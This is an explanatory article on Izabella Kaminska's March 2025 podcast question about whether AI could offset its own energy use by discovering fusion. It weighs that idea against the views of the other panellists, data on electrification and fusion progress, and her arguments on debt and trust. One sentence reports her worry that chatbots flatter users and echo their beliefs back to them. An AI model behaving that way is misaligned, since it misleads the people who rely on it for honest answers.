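# Izabella Kaminska on AI and the limits of energy and resources

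## Who Kaminska is and what she has said about AI and energy

Izabella Kaminska is a financial journalist who founded and edits The Blind Spot, a finance and business news website. She used to edit FT Alphaville, the markets and finance blog of the *Financial Times*. In March 2025 she joined a panel on the podcast *The Great Simplification* to talk about energy, debt and war. She brought up the energy going into artificial intelligence and asked the others whether AI might make up for it by discovering an abundant new energy source. The host, Nate Hagens, and the petroleum geologist Art Berman both gave reasons to doubt this.

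Electricity demand from data centres has grown quickly since Kaminska spoke. It rose 17% in 2025, while electricity demand worldwide rose 3%, according to *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and use. Kaminska's contribution lasted about a minute in a conversation of nearly an hour and a half, and it ended with a question. Her career and the programme help explain why she asked it, and why she asked it there.

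### From gas markets to The Blind Spot

Kaminska started in 2001 as a junior reporter on the *Warsaw Business Journal*, according to The Blind Spot's *About Us*. She then worked in Azerbaijan for the *Caspian Business News* and reported from Kabul as a freelancer in 2003. The following year she joined the oil company BP as an associate editor of its internal magazine. After the Reuters graduate trainee programme, she covered European natural gas for Platts, which reports on commodity markets, and then moved to the broadcaster CNBC in London as a producer on *Squawk Box*. She had therefore worked in oil and gas before she made her name in finance. Some of that background came through on the podcast, where her first answer, to a question about energy and statecraft, was largely about refineries.

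Kaminska spent 13 years at the *Financial Times*, finishing as editor of FT Alphaville. She explained why she left in *Welcome to the Blind Spot*, a letter to readers of her new site. She complained that centralising forces kept large news organisations from questioning consensus. She thought this especially hampered their coverage of markets, because "Asset prices don't care about taboos, feelings or sensitivities."

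Kaminska is the founder and editor of The Blind Spot. From February 2023 until the end of 2025 she was also senior finance editor at Politico Europe, and she held both posts when she appeared on the podcast. In 2023 she told readers of The Blind Spot that the Politico job took four days of her week and that the two outlets were working together. In January 2026, *Kaminska departs Politico to launch The Blind Spot* (Roush, 2026) reported that she had left to concentrate on the site, which, despite the headline, had already been running for several years.

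### Money as a claim on energy

Nate Hagens hosts *The Great Simplification* and directs the Institute for the Study of Energy and Our Future, an American non-profit founded in 2008. The programme is named after an economic and cultural transition he expects to begin soon. According to the summary in Podnews' *The Great Simplification with Nate Hagens*, the programme aims to educate listeners about the "energetic, physical, and social constraints ahead."

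His outlook belongs to ecological economics, which studies the economy as a physical system that depends on energy, materials and living nature. In this view, people hold money to buy things, and making those things takes energy and materials, so a bank balance, a pension or a government bond is a claim on future supplies of both. Banks and governments can create new claims quickly, but mines, power stations and refineries take years to build and depend on fuel and ore being available. If the claims grow faster than the supply, their holders will eventually get less than they expected, because prices rise or borrowers default.

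Suppose a town's power station delivers 100 units of energy a year and the town's bank has issued 100 notes, each good for one unit. The bank then adds 5% more notes every year, while the station's output grows by only 2% a year. After ten years there are 163 notes for 122 units, so each note buys three-quarters of a unit. After twenty years it buys a little over half. No one has cheated anyone, and the notes may change hands without trouble for most of that time because few people try to redeem their notes at the same time.

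The town could avoid this problem by using energy more efficiently, though, because its people want warm houses and running machines rather than energy itself. If their equipment gets 3% more work from each unit of energy every year, the useful work available grows by about 5% a year, and the notes keep their full value. How worried one should be therefore depends a good deal on how long efficiency can keep improving at about that rate.

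Michael Every, a strategist at the Dutch bank Rabobank and another guest in March 2025, made the same point in terms of public spending. He said Europe faced hard limits on energy, resources, labour and physical goods, but a much looser limit on capital, because governments can print money. He complained that colleagues in the markets watched bond yields and paid too little attention to the physical economy.

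### Hagens on the "country of geniuses"

Hagens applied this outlook to AI at length in February 2026, in a solo commentary on an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had compared the powerful AI he expects within a few years to a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre. Hagens, who told his audience that he was no AI expert, found the comparison useful but added that a country "also has a metabolism." It uses energy and materials and needs infrastructure and supply chains.

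AI's metabolism begins with compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, which chips in data centres supply. The rate at which a large site uses energy is measured in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. The total energy it uses over a period is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A site that draws 1 GW continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 TWh. Hagens mentioned at the 2025 roundtable that Americans use energy at a rate of about 10,000 watts each. On that figure, a 1 GW site uses as much as roughly 100,000 Americans, although the comparison is loose because his number covers fuel of all kinds and the site runs on electricity.

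Hagens also listed silicon, copper, cooling systems, water, concrete and transmission lines. His main criticism of Amodei was that the essay had almost nothing about these needs or about ecological limits. He concluded that data centres will compete with other users for energy, water, land and industrial capacity, and he thought they were already pricing some of those users out. He also concluded that the constraints will appear where people in technology seldom look, in permits, grid capacity, fuel costs and local water shortages.

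His evidence for this was thin in places. The most specific item was the price of silver, which had passed $115 an ounce that week and by his account now made up 40% of the cost of a solar panel. That price affects the cost of adding solar power, but it is little guide to AI's share of the demand for silver, which he did not estimate. He also said that expected copper needs far exceed projected supply, again without giving a separate figure for data centres.

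Hagens understood Amodei's essay to look forward to a world in which output grows by 10 to 20% a year. He reckoned that this would double the economy every five to ten years, but it would actually take about seven years at 10% and under four at 20%. At the lower rate, the economy would be some 17 times its present size after three decades. Hagens asked whether such a world was physically possible, and whether the country of geniuses might speed humanity towards its limits rather than help it escape them, as Amodei hopes.

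He left these as questions and did not calculate how much energy the growth would require. That would be difficult, because GDP measures what people pay, and a new medicine or better software can be worth a great deal without using much steel or fuel. Such growth would strain the physical economy far less than the same percentage growth in cars and buildings. Hagens mentioned efficiency gains in passing, but his doubt is justified only if they fall well short of 10% a year, and he gave no argument that they would. However, gains anywhere near that size would have to continue for decades for the forecast to hold, so its defenders also need to argue that they would.

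Hagens also linked AI to debt in the commentary. He suggested that governments have made more promises than they can keep by ordinary means, and have turned to AI as the last thing that might raise output fast enough to honour them. In his view, the financial system survives in some form if AI delivers a new surplus in time, but if AI fails, he thinks states may break up because the physical world cannot meet their promises. Hagens called this partly speculation, but it explains why he discusses AI on a programme about energy. In his account, AI consumes the physical supply on which all existing claims depend, while governments are counting on it to enlarge that supply.

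### The roundtable of March 2025

Kaminska had raised a related thought nearly a year earlier in The Great Simplification's *The Mad Scramble for Power* (2025), the sixteenth of Hagens's "Reality Roundtables". Hagens recorded the discussion on 10 March 2025 and published it on 24 March. The other guests were Berman, who has worked in the oil and gas industry for more than 40 years and specialises in American shale, and Every, who follows geopolitics and markets for Rabobank from Singapore. Unlike Kaminska, both had been on the programme before.

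Kaminska and Hagens discussed geopolitics, debt and energy, and how far the three now overlap. Hagens opened by asking what part energy plays in statecraft. They went on to discuss American oil exports, the cost of rearming Europe, the power of bond markets over governments, the war in Ukraine, Donald Trump's methods and the political cycles described by the ancient historian Polybius. Kaminska spoke mostly about shortages of refining capacity, the limits of public borrowing and the danger of a collapse in trust.

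AI took up very little of the episode. The episode's notes have more than fifty timed entries, none of which mentions AI; the closest are entries on quantum computing and on the limits of fusion as a source of electricity. Kaminska first mentioned AI about half an hour in, as one of the things with civilian uses that defence spending might pay for. She returned to it about seven minutes later, this time in connection with energy. That passage, including replies from Hagens and Berman, lasts a little over three minutes out of 88.

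The passage is short, so its wording matters, but the wording is slightly uncertain because the transcript published by The Great Simplification is machine-generated and hasn't been proofread. The transcript, which gives her surname as "Kaska", has her saying that "so much energy is now being directed" to AI innovation. "Energy" is much more likely to mean physical energy here than effort or enthusiasm, because she turned next to Berman's doubts about renewables and the prospect of fusion.

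She then compared the strategy to a slingshot manoeuvre in a Hollywood film. The idea is to spend the energy now and hope that AI becomes clever enough to discover a source that makes up for it. She attributed this thinking to people she talks to in technology. She sounded drawn to it ("maybe we can make it"), but she took no firmer position and finished by asking the panel whether it was "totally fanciful thinking". She gave no figure for AI's energy consumption and did not predict either that AI will hit an energy limit or that it will break through one.

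The other speakers raised the objections. Hagens warned that very cheap energy would let people plunder every other resource. Berman replied that fusion would supply only electricity, which is a small part of final energy, meaning all the energy delivered to users, including petrol for cars and gas for furnaces. Every spoke instead about AI and quantum computing as a military race, which led Kaminska to her only other remark connecting these technologies with energy. She said that if a breakthrough in code-breaking destroyed trust, finance could not survive and the world would fall back into a kind of dark age, which would at least be "very good for energy consumption", since consumption would collapse.

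Hagens ended by inviting all three guests back within three to five months. The reunion is not among The Great Simplification's *Reality Roundtables* through March 2026. Every returned that month with the analyst Craig Tindale to discuss AI, rare earths and the contest for resources, but Kaminska has only one recorded appearance on the programme.

She wrote about AI at greater length in August 2025, this time focusing on a different sort of limit. *AI's trillion-dollar Snow Crash problem* (Kaminska, 2025) describes her arguments with former colleagues who dismissed the technology. She found it useful for working through her notes and tidying her prose, but did not trust it to look things up. She worried that chatbots flatter users and feed users' beliefs back to them, and she suggested that the limits to artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most kinds of work) might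 lie in the human mind.

Part of that essay does come close to Hagens' view of money. Kaminska argued that many professional jobs exist to ration status and scarce goods. If AI helps everyone write a stronger application or a more persuasive letter, everyone's claim improves, but there is no more to share than before. She thought AI could add broad economic value where it increased actual output, and her examples were physical: smarter factories, cheaper houses and more effective antibiotics.

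## The argument that AI could discover new sources of energy

Kaminska turned to AI while discussing war, about 38 minutes into the recording by The Great Simplification. She said that countries in a zero-sum contest negotiate with whatever strength they have, and that an actual war leaves everyone worse off. War sometimes forces inventions that move a society into its next phase, she said, but with a terrible loss of life. She was looking for another route to growth and wondered whether the energy now going into AI might provide one. In this slingshot idea, which she attributed to people in technology, AI would make up for the energy used on it by learning to "crack fusion" or finding some other nearly free source.

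She did not spell the argument out further, but it depends on the premises that present energy sources cannot sustain growth for much longer, that AI can become capable enough to solve fusion or a similar problem, that people can build the result at scale in time, and that the new energy can replace present sources in their uses.

The slingshot works only if the new energy arrives "in time". Let D be the years until the discovery, B the years it takes to build enough plants to matter, and S the years for which present supplies can carry the load, including AI's own. D + B must be less than S. To take invented numbers, if D is 10, B is 25 and S is 32, the new energy arrives three years late. If AI cuts D to 5, the energy arrives two years early, provided that running the AI shortens S by less than two years. The wager is that using energy for AI will reduce D + B by more than it reduces S.

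### Whether growth needs a new source

Berman supplied the first premise a few minutes before Kaminska spoke. He said that oil was reaching a "peak plateau", and that if supply and consumption went flat or fell, the world could no longer grow as it has for 75 years. Answering listeners' questions in June 2025, Hagens said that production had peaked in November 2018 and had since been a couple of million barrels lower. Oil use still grew by 0.6% in 2025, and use of every other energy source grew too, according to the IEA figures in Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide*. Such slow growth in oil use is compatible with the plateau Berman described.

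In the same episode, Hagens considered whether AI might make the oil supply last longer and so lengthen S. Drillers now use sensors and software to steer the bit and adjust pressure as they drill, and he estimated that this lets a company with 15 rigs do the same work with about one and a half fewer. But depletion is working against this gain, and he did not expect AI to raise the supply of oil dramatically.

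The argument is weaker when extended from oil to energy in general. In *The Electrotech Revolution*, a slide deck for the energy think tank Ember, Walter, Butler-Sloss and Bond (2025) calculate that the Earth receives about 50,000 exajoules of sunlight every five days, more than the roughly 44,700 exajoules in all known reserves of coal, oil and gas. They think solar and wind could already supply 70 to 80% of electricity at a cost comparable with fossil fuels. Economies can also grow without using more energy. According to the Energy Transitions Commission's *An Electrified and Resilient Future Beyond Fossil Fuels* (2026), the world could double its GDP by 2050 while using 24% less final energy than today, mostly through electrification and efficiency.

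Neither Berman nor Kaminska would readily accept this. Berman compared the energy transition to "childish dreams", and Kaminska said near the end of the programme that leaders should have admitted how much renewables would reduce people's welfare and wealth. The optimistic figures also describe what is possible, and most of the panels, batteries and power lines do not exist yet. But if the optimists are even roughly right, the world already has an abundant energy source and lacks enough equipment to use it. Any new source AI found would then be an alternative to that one, so finding it would matter much less.

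### What AI has contributed to fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Physicists have long known which reactions to use. The difficulty is keeping a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms, dense and stable for long enough. The machine must also withstand the conditions inside it and produce power at a price people will pay. "Cracking" fusion therefore means solving many problems in physics and engineering, and AI has begun to help with some of them.

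The most striking result is mathematical. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors*, reported that in October 2026 Google's model Gemini 4 Argon helped overturn a 59-year-old conjecture about the magnetic fields in fusion reactors in a few hours. Nineteen months earlier, Every had told the roundtable that AI had until recently been like a badly trained intern, enthusiastic and talentless. The premise that AI can become capable enough to discover new sources of energy looks much stronger now than when Kaminska asked about it.

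Researchers at Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory have developed AI software, called PACMAN, to help control fusion plasma. Plasma can become unstable within a few thousandths of a second, too fast for a human operator to respond, so PACMAN makes the immediate decisions while people set the goals. The team tested it successfully in five experiments on a real fusion system, according to gHale's *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (2026). The UK Atomic Energy Authority's *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026) describes an agreement to link the Princeton laboratory's AI platform, STELLAR-AI, with a British supercomputer called SUNRISE.

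These cases do not support the slingshot argument equally. Kaminska's technologists want to spend energy on ever more capable general models, and Gemini's result supports that approach. A controller that has to act within milliseconds is presumably much smaller and more specialised. If most of AI's help to fusion comes from software like this, fusion research could benefit without a vast expansion of data centres.

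### From a result to a power plant

Only one machine in the world has achieved net fusion energy, according to *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026). The article, on the blog of the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), gives the company's reasons for expecting its demonstration machine, SPARC, to be next. Net energy here means that the fusion reactions produce more energy than goes into heating the plasma, so the ratio of the two, called Q, is above 1.

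A power station needs far more than that. Suppose a plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity, and its heaters deliver half of the electricity they draw to the plasma. Putting 100 units of heat into the plasma then takes 200 units of electricity. At a Q of 1, the reactions add another 100 units of heat, and the plant turns the combined 200 into only 80 units of electricity. It needs a Q of 4 to generate the 200 units its heaters draw, and a higher Q to also run the magnets and pumps and have electricity left to sell.

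SPARC was "about 80% complete" in August 2026, according to Commonwealth Fusion Systems' chief executive, Bob Mumgaard. Trabish (2026) added in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* that experts disagree about how soon fusion could be commercial. The company raised $1 billion that summer, after raising $863 million the year before, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026).

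Its planned power plant, ARC, is at an earlier stage. In June, *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant* (Proctor, 2026) described five peer-reviewed papers the company had published on the plant's physics. In September, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced what it called its largest single order of superconducting tape, placed with the Japanese manufacturer Fujikura to speed up the development of ARC plants. Buying components in bulk suggests that the company does not see ARC as a distant prospect. But neither the papers nor the order shows that the approach can produce net energy, which SPARC has yet to demonstrate.

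Even if AI helped discover a new source of energy, building enough plants to matter would take a long time. The world used 28,200 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*. Supplying a tenth of that would take about 320 fusion plants of 1 GW each, running continuously. If the first opened tomorrow and the number then doubled every three years, the 320th would open in about 25 years. The IEA also expects demand to rise by about 1,100 TWh a year until 2030, and meeting that growth with fusion would take about 125 more plants every year.

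The slingshot would also use energy sooner than it returned it, because data centres are faster to build than power plants and transmission lines. According to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, a large technology company can design and build a data centre in 18 to 24 months, while new generating capacity typically takes several years and high-voltage lines take seven to ten or more. AI may well shorten D, and it could reduce B somewhat by improving designs and controls. It is harder to see how it would take many years off the permits, lawsuits and construction involved in a power line.

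### Berman's reply: fusion only makes electricity

Berman granted almost all of this. He said that even if fusion becomes commercial in five years, with or without AI, it "doesn't change anything", because it is good only for electric power and does not suit the other 80% of energy use. He named steel, concrete, plastics and fertiliser, and said that a replacement for fossil fuels at that scale "isn't even on the horizon". Kaminska did not return to the point.

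His figure is about right for today. The IEA's *Electrification* puts electricity at around 23% of final energy, which leaves 77% for everything else. The agency's forecast of electricity demand puts it at 21% of total final consumption for 2025. The difference may be because total final consumption normally includes oil and gas used as raw material for plastics and other products.

Fusion could replace more than a fifth of the world's fuel, though. About 40% of the world's total energy supply goes into making electricity, and power stations typically waste 50 to 65% of what they burn. Fusion plants that replaced coal and gas stations would save all the fuel those stations burn, including the part now lost as waste heat, even if no cars or furnaces were replaced.

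Much more could run on electricity than does today. The IEA estimates that electricity's share of energy use would rise to 33% if people electrified everything that makes economic sense to electrify at current prices. In a scenario from the International Renewable Energy Agency, the share reaches 35% in 2035 and more than 50% in 2050, according to *Energy transition*, from COP30, the 2025 UN climate conference. Walter and colleagues estimate that it is technically possible to electrify more than 75% of present energy demand, excluding fuels used as raw material.

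Of every 100 units of final energy used today, 23 are electricity and 77 are something else, mostly fuel. On Ember's ceiling, electricity could take over the work of 52 of those 77 units, leaving 25. This would take fewer than 52 units of electricity, because electric machines waste less. The Energy Transitions Commission estimates that heat pumps, electric cookers and electric cars use between a fifth and a half as much energy as the alternatives. Some industrial processes save less, so the figure used here is a half throughout. Then 26 extra units of electricity would do the work of 52 units of fuel, and the new total would be 23 + 26 + 25, or 74 units. Electricity would supply two-thirds of that total, and Berman's objection would apply to 25 of the original 100 units rather than 77.

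Industry is where he has the best case. Electricity meets about a fifth of its energy needs now, and the median across 1,600 scenarios is 35% by 2050, or 51% in those with strong climate policy, according to Rosenow, in *Industry*. Rosenow worked on the analysis behind the University of Oxford's *Industrial electrification is now a security imperative, finds Oxford analysis* (2026), in which the researchers conclude that industry could ultimately electrify up to 90% of its energy demand. Much of the easier part is heat at modest temperatures. In lighter industries such as food and textiles, which use around 30% of industrial energy, about three-quarters of the heat is below 200 °C, according to the IEA's *Can low-temperature heat in factories be electrified competitively?*

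Steel, cement and chemicals are harder to electrify, as Rosenow concedes. They need very high temperatures and changes to the production process. Plasma torches and induction heating are becoming available for some of this work, and engineers are developing ways to make steel by electrolysis. Fertiliser needs hydrogen, which electricity can split from water at a cost. Plastics need carbon, which electricity can't supply. ETC's *Carbon Molecules Summary Role of Electrification and Hydrogen* puts carbon-based fuels at 31% of final energy in 2050 in a scenario the commission calls clearly feasible, and still at 17% in one with technical breakthroughs and no constraint on electrification.

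Berman was right that fusion would leave a serious remainder, but wrong that it would change nothing. He also treated the remainder as fixed. Rosenow attributes industry's slow progress mainly to electricity costing more than gas, and the slingshot argument is about making energy cheap. Cheap fusion power would give factories a reason to switch that they now lack. They would still have to replace long-lived equipment, which adds years to B, and a fusion plant could be expensive to build even with free fuel.

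### Hagens on what people would do with cheap energy

Hagens worried instead that the plan might succeed. He first responded to Kaminska that one has to define the "we" that AI would save. He said that if energy were "too cheap to meter", people would consume every other resource as if at an all-you-can-eat buffet in Las Vegas, and would probably ruin the planet and its remaining biodiversity, unless the world also had a different system of governance. In June 2025 he called governance "probably the granddaddy of all risks", and said he expected societies to prioritize power for AI over the basic needs of poor people.

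His argument relies on the rebound effect, the rise in use that follows when energy, or a service that needs it, becomes cheaper. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when he observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. How large the effect is depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If the elasticity is constant at e, then

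new use ÷ old use = (old price ÷ new price)^e

When the price halves, the ratio in brackets is 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, use is multiplied by the square root of 2, a rise of about 41%. At an elasticity of 1, use doubles.

Under this formula, Hagens's argument requires a lower elasticity than Jevons's did. When an engine becomes twice as efficient, each job takes half the coal, so 41% more jobs still means 29% less coal. Total use rises only if the elasticity is above 1. When the energy itself becomes cheaper, no such saving offsets the extra demand, so any elasticity above zero means more energy use.

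But mining and logging would not necessarily rise as much as energy use. Suppose energy makes up a fifth of the cost of a tonne of copper. Halving the energy price then lowers the cost of copper by only 10%. If sellers pass this on, demand for copper rises by about 5% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 11% at an elasticity of 1. Those increases are real but modest. Hagens would need to show that energy is a large part of the cost, or that cheap energy opens up deposits and forests that are now too expensive to reach. The second seems plausible for low-grade ores.

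His reply would also be weaker if demand levelled off, since people want only so much heating, or if cheap energy went into recycling metals and desalinating water. Limits on extraction, which he allowed for, would weaken it further. The reply is also in some tension with his own forecast. He said in June 2025 that AI might remove or shrink the incomes of perhaps half the population in the coming decade, and that people would then be unable to afford as much energy. In that case there would not be much of a rebound.

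### Every on security and cost

Every said little about fusion. He told the others that AI is a matter of national security and "not about profits", whatever people in the markets think. He said that the first military power to reach very advanced AI and working quantum computers could read its rivals' communications and disarm them overnight, and that the United States and China were racing to get there.

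If he is right, cost will not limit AI for long. A company stops adding data centres when the next one would earn less than it costs to build and run. A government that fears defeat does not stop there, and will pay more for power than any commercial user, or take it by order. Physical limits would still apply, because even a government cannot quickly get transformers that are unavailable. Every had made the same distinction about European rearmament. He overstated the case by denying that profit plays any part, since the companies building AI have investors and lenders to satisfy, but even a partial security motive would keep the spending going after the returns had stopped justifying it.

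This partly supports the slingshot argument, because it makes it more likely that someone will keep paying for ever more capable AI. But governments in an arms race also decide what the machines work on, and the governments Every described would use them for codes and weapons first. That would use up the energy and shorten S, with little of the energy having gone into the search for a new source.

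## Her wider argument about industrial capacity, public money and trust

Every assumed that a frightened government will find the money for AI. Kaminska spent much of her time on The Great Simplification giving reasons to doubt that Western governments still have that money, or that they can easily turn it into fuel and factories. AI comes up only a few times in this part of her argument.

### Refineries

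Her first example was motor fuel. Donald Trump's administration wanted more drilling and lower prices, but she thought this would be hard because the United States is short of refineries. She said almost nobody will invest in new ones while a move away from oil is expected. She called talk of American energy independence a bit misleading because, although the country produces a great deal of oil, cars can't run on it until it is refined.

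Refining is the bottleneck in this account, the stage of a supply chain with the least capacity, which sets the output of the whole. Suppose a country's wells supply 100 barrels of crude a day and its refineries can process 80:

fuel output = the smaller of 100 and 80 = 80 barrels

If drillers raise the crude supply from 100 to 120 barrels, fuel output stays at 80 and the unrefined surplus doubles from 20 to 40. Adding 10 barrels of refining capacity would instead raise output to 90. Once refining capacity exceeds the crude supply, more drilling raises output again.

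Scarce fuel and plentiful crude should make refining profitable, yet investment is lacking, which Kaminska attributed to "the transition factors". For example, a hypothetical refinery that costs $10 billion and earns $1 billion a year needs ten years to pay for itself, even before interest. An investor who expects electric cars to ruin the business in eight years won't build it, however good today's margins are. The fuel shortage then continues even if that forecast is wrong.

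Berman agreed with her. He said American producers already pump more oil than the country's refineries can use, so they export about 4 million barrels a day, while the country imports about the same amount from Canada. But he said European refiners turn the light American crude into petrol and sell it abroad. As long as refineries elsewhere have spare capacity, more American drilling can put more fuel on the world market and lower its price. Kaminska's argument is therefore stronger on independence than on prices.

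She did not apply the bottleneck argument to data centres in this conversation, but it easily extends to them. Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, describes AI as dependent on energy, chips and minerals. A country with enough chips for 10 GW of data centres but enough grid connections for only 6 GW can run only 6 GW, however many more chips it buys. Her point about investors may also apply. A power company that doubts that AI's demand for electricity will last has much the same reason to hold back investment as an oil company that doubts the future of petrol.

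### Fiscal room and the bond market

Berman thought Washington could overcome investors' reluctance with subsidies, tax credits and the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Kaminska was less sure how much more the United States could pay for. Hagens had asked whether a country that issues the world's reserve currency should leave its own oil in the ground, print money and buy other countries' oil. Kaminska likened the idea to Joseph in the Bible storing supplies for a future crisis, and found it admirable. But she said America's "fiscal headroom" to print money was running out. Fiscal headroom usually means how much more money a government can borrow or create before lenders demand much higher interest or the currency loses value.

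Berman said that until the early 1970s the United States preferred to buy foreign oil and keep its own. Every thought doing so again would make perfect sense at $10 or $20 a barrel. At $20, replacing 10 million barrels a day of American oil would add $73 billion a year to the country's import bill. At $70, roughly the price when they spoke, it would add about $255 billion, and the extra demand would push the price up further. Foreigners would have to be willing to hold the additional dollars, and Kaminska objects that their willingness has a limit.

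She thought Europe had already reached such a limit. Asked whether bond markets would start to dictate what governments can spend, she said yes and gave the example of Liz Truss, the British prime minister who lost office within weeks in 2022 after her unfunded tax cuts set off a fall in government bond prices. Kaminska had defended Truss at more length in January 2025 on MacroVoices, a podcast for investors, arguing that Britain's underlying finances were the real problem. She also blamed the Bank of England for letting pension funds become overexposed to government bonds, so that they had to find cash quickly when prices fell. As evidence, she pointed out that yields under the Labour chancellor Rachel Reeves were by then at least as high as under Truss.

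That evidence supports her view of Britain's finances more than it clears Truss. By Kaminska's account, the damage in 2022 came from sudden demands for cash, so how fast yields rose mattered as well as how high they went. Similar yields more than two years later don't show that the tax cuts were harmless.

Kaminska told MacroVoices that Truss's plan was perhaps a "Hollywood maneuver" that might not work but was the last hope. Two months later she used almost the same image for the slingshot argument. Both involve spending first and relying on a later gain to make up for it. She was drawn to such gambles because she thought ordinary policy had run out of ways to produce growth. If she is right, such gambles are easier to justify but no more likely to succeed.

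She expected governments to respond to the bond market with financial repression, meaning policies that hold interest rates down or steer savings into government debt so that the state can borrow cheaply. She credited this view to the investment strategist Russell Napier. Suppose a government's debt equals a year's GDP, it pays 2% interest, inflation is 5%, the economy grows by 1% and the budget is otherwise balanced. After a year, the ratio of debt to GDP is

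100% × 1.02 ÷ (1.05 × 1.01) ≈ 96%

After ten years it is about 68%. Savers who reinvested their interest in the same bonds would have lost about a quarter of their purchasing power. Since most savers would sell if they could, the government has to restrict their alternatives. Kaminska therefore expected open democracies to become more closed and more like China.

She also thought the United States could not rebalance its economy without a transfer of wealth, an argument she took from the former Credit Suisse analyst Zoltan Pozsar. In her summary, the richest tenth of Americans account for half of consumption and federal deficits pay for the other half. The claim about deficits is too strong, since most other households live largely on wages. Financial repression would be one way to make such a transfer, because it takes from bondholders and leaves the state with more to spend.

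### Rearmament as a way to revive investment

Kaminska said European voters choose more welfare whichever party they support, so no government can get austerity through. She hoped fear of war would bring about the change that elections could not. Mobilising the economy, whether or not war comes, might attract investment and make people think more about production. She called this potentially a "noble lie" and "our one shot to get the economy going".

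She added the condition that the spending must be dual use. Very expensive weapons do little for the population, whereas investment that also serves manufacturing can keep raising output for years. She said "AI comes into that as well," but not what the AI would do or how much energy it would take.

The condition is demanding. Suppose a government borrows €100 at 3%, close to the German rate Hagens mentioned, and collects 40% of any extra output in tax. The extra tax covers the interest only if the investment raises output by €7.50 a year. If financial repression holds the interest rate down to 1%, €2.50 is enough. Her two expectations fit together because cheap borrowing would let governments justify projects that could not otherwise pay for themselves.

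Every agreed that governments would turn to financial repression, so he worried less than she did about bond markets and more about shortages of labour, energy and goods. He thought an extra 1.5% of GDP for defence was about right to give Europe some momentum. But if defence needs 3.5%, infrastructure 1% and energy 2%, the total is 6.5%. With unemployment in Europe already fairly low, new arms factories would then have to take many of their workers from existing employers. Berman added that energy costs European manufacturers three or four times what their competitors pay.

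The evidence from 2026 supports Every, at least on AI. Oxford Economics' *No US-style AI investment boom to drive EU growth* (2026) judges AI investment unlikely to drive EU growth in the near term. It attributes the lack of an American-style boom to planning and energy constraints, and describes the EU's AI sector as small and heavily reliant on imports. Imports matter for Kaminska's argument because money spent on foreign chips raises output mainly where the chips are made. The forecast covers AI investment in general, though, and a defence programme that bought European software or drones might do better.

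A boom could also bring back the problem with bonds. According to *AI spend in US could be good for bonds in Europe*, finance leaders at a conference in Frankfurt warned that heavy investment in chips, energy and data centres might make inflation more persistent. Investors usually want higher yields when they expect more inflation. European governments that copied the American boom might therefore pay more to borrow, unless they also held rates down.

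Kaminska's own remarks to MacroVoices in January provide another objection. She said that the West needed less government intervention, and recalled stories of Soviet manufacturers who made absurdly long couches because quotas encouraged it. She also suspected that the growth produced by Joe Biden's industrial policy came partly at China's expense and would not last. A promise to spend a fixed share of GDP on defence has a similar weakness to Soviet quotas, because spending on useless weapons counts as much as spending on useful ones. Her dual-use condition is meant to prevent this, but she did not say who would enforce it.

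### Trust, and AI as a "logic machine"

The noble lie is also hard to reconcile with her warnings about disinformation. Kaminska told the roundtable that every war reflects the technology of its time, and that the next would be mainly an information war. She said trust in the financial system will collapse completely unless states agree on some limit to disinformation. She thought Trump added a little stability by being "a very reliable liar", presumably because people discount what he says.

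Finance needs trust because a lender gives up money now for a promise of repayment later. If voters and savers learned that their government had exaggerated a threat to get factories built, they would have less reason to believe its next promise, including its promise to repay. Kaminska conceded that European leaders were playing up the danger from Russia for their own benefit. Yet at the end of the programme, her one appeal to the ruling elite was to be more honest. She did not explain how a government could follow both pieces of advice.

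Code-breaking threatens trust more directly. Banks rely on cryptography to check that a payment order comes from the account holder. If an enemy could forge such orders at will, banks could no longer be sure who owned what, and much lending and trade would stop. This danger prompted Kaminska's aside about energy consumption. A collapse would cut consumption by stopping production, even though people would still need heat and transport. Hagens, who treats money as a claim on energy, argues that an energy shortage eventually breaks finance, whereas in this case a financial failure would leave energy unused.

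Two months earlier, on MacroVoices, she had been more hopeful about what AI could do for trust. She called AIs "logic machines" that can cross-check huge numbers of facts and reveal contradictions, which might expose frauds and secret slush funds that no journalist could find alone. She thought citizen journalists were already using them this way, and more inventively than the mainstream press. All this depended on being able to trust AIs to tell the truth, and in her essay that August she was much warier of chatbots on this point.

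Kaminska argued in the same interview that a fact can be public for years and change nothing until it becomes politically accepted, which would be a problem even for a truthful AI. She said investors often misjudge when a fact will gain that acceptance, although in theory markets quickly reflect anything public. Her clearest example was the British Post Office, whose faulty computer system made honest branch managers look like thieves and sent some to prison. Much of the story was public for years, but it became a national scandal only after the broadcaster ITV dramatised it.

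She called this delay "the bottleneck", and her reasoning about refineries applies to it. AI may help people find many more buried contradictions, but if the public can take in only a few scandals at a time, most of the new discoveries will add to the backlog. The Post Office case also shows that finding a contradiction is not enough. The managers' accounts contradicted the computer's records from the beginning, but the authorities believed the computer.

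### The earlier argument over bitcoin

Kaminska's former blog, FT Alphaville, was involved in a dispute about the energy used by computing well before the roundtable. Bitcoin miners run large numbers of computers that compete to add entries to a shared ledger, which lets users make payments without trusting a bank. AIER, an American free-market research institute, published an article attacking Kaminska and two other FT Alphaville writers for complaining about the electricity this uses. The article criticised the three as a group, so it is weak evidence of what Kaminska herself had argued.

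AIER answered that bitcoin's impact was small globally, and that other people's use of energy was nobody else's business. The second answer holds only while there is enough electricity for everyone. Where a local grid is at capacity, one buyer's use raises the price for others or delays their connection, whether the buyer is mining bitcoin or training an AI model.

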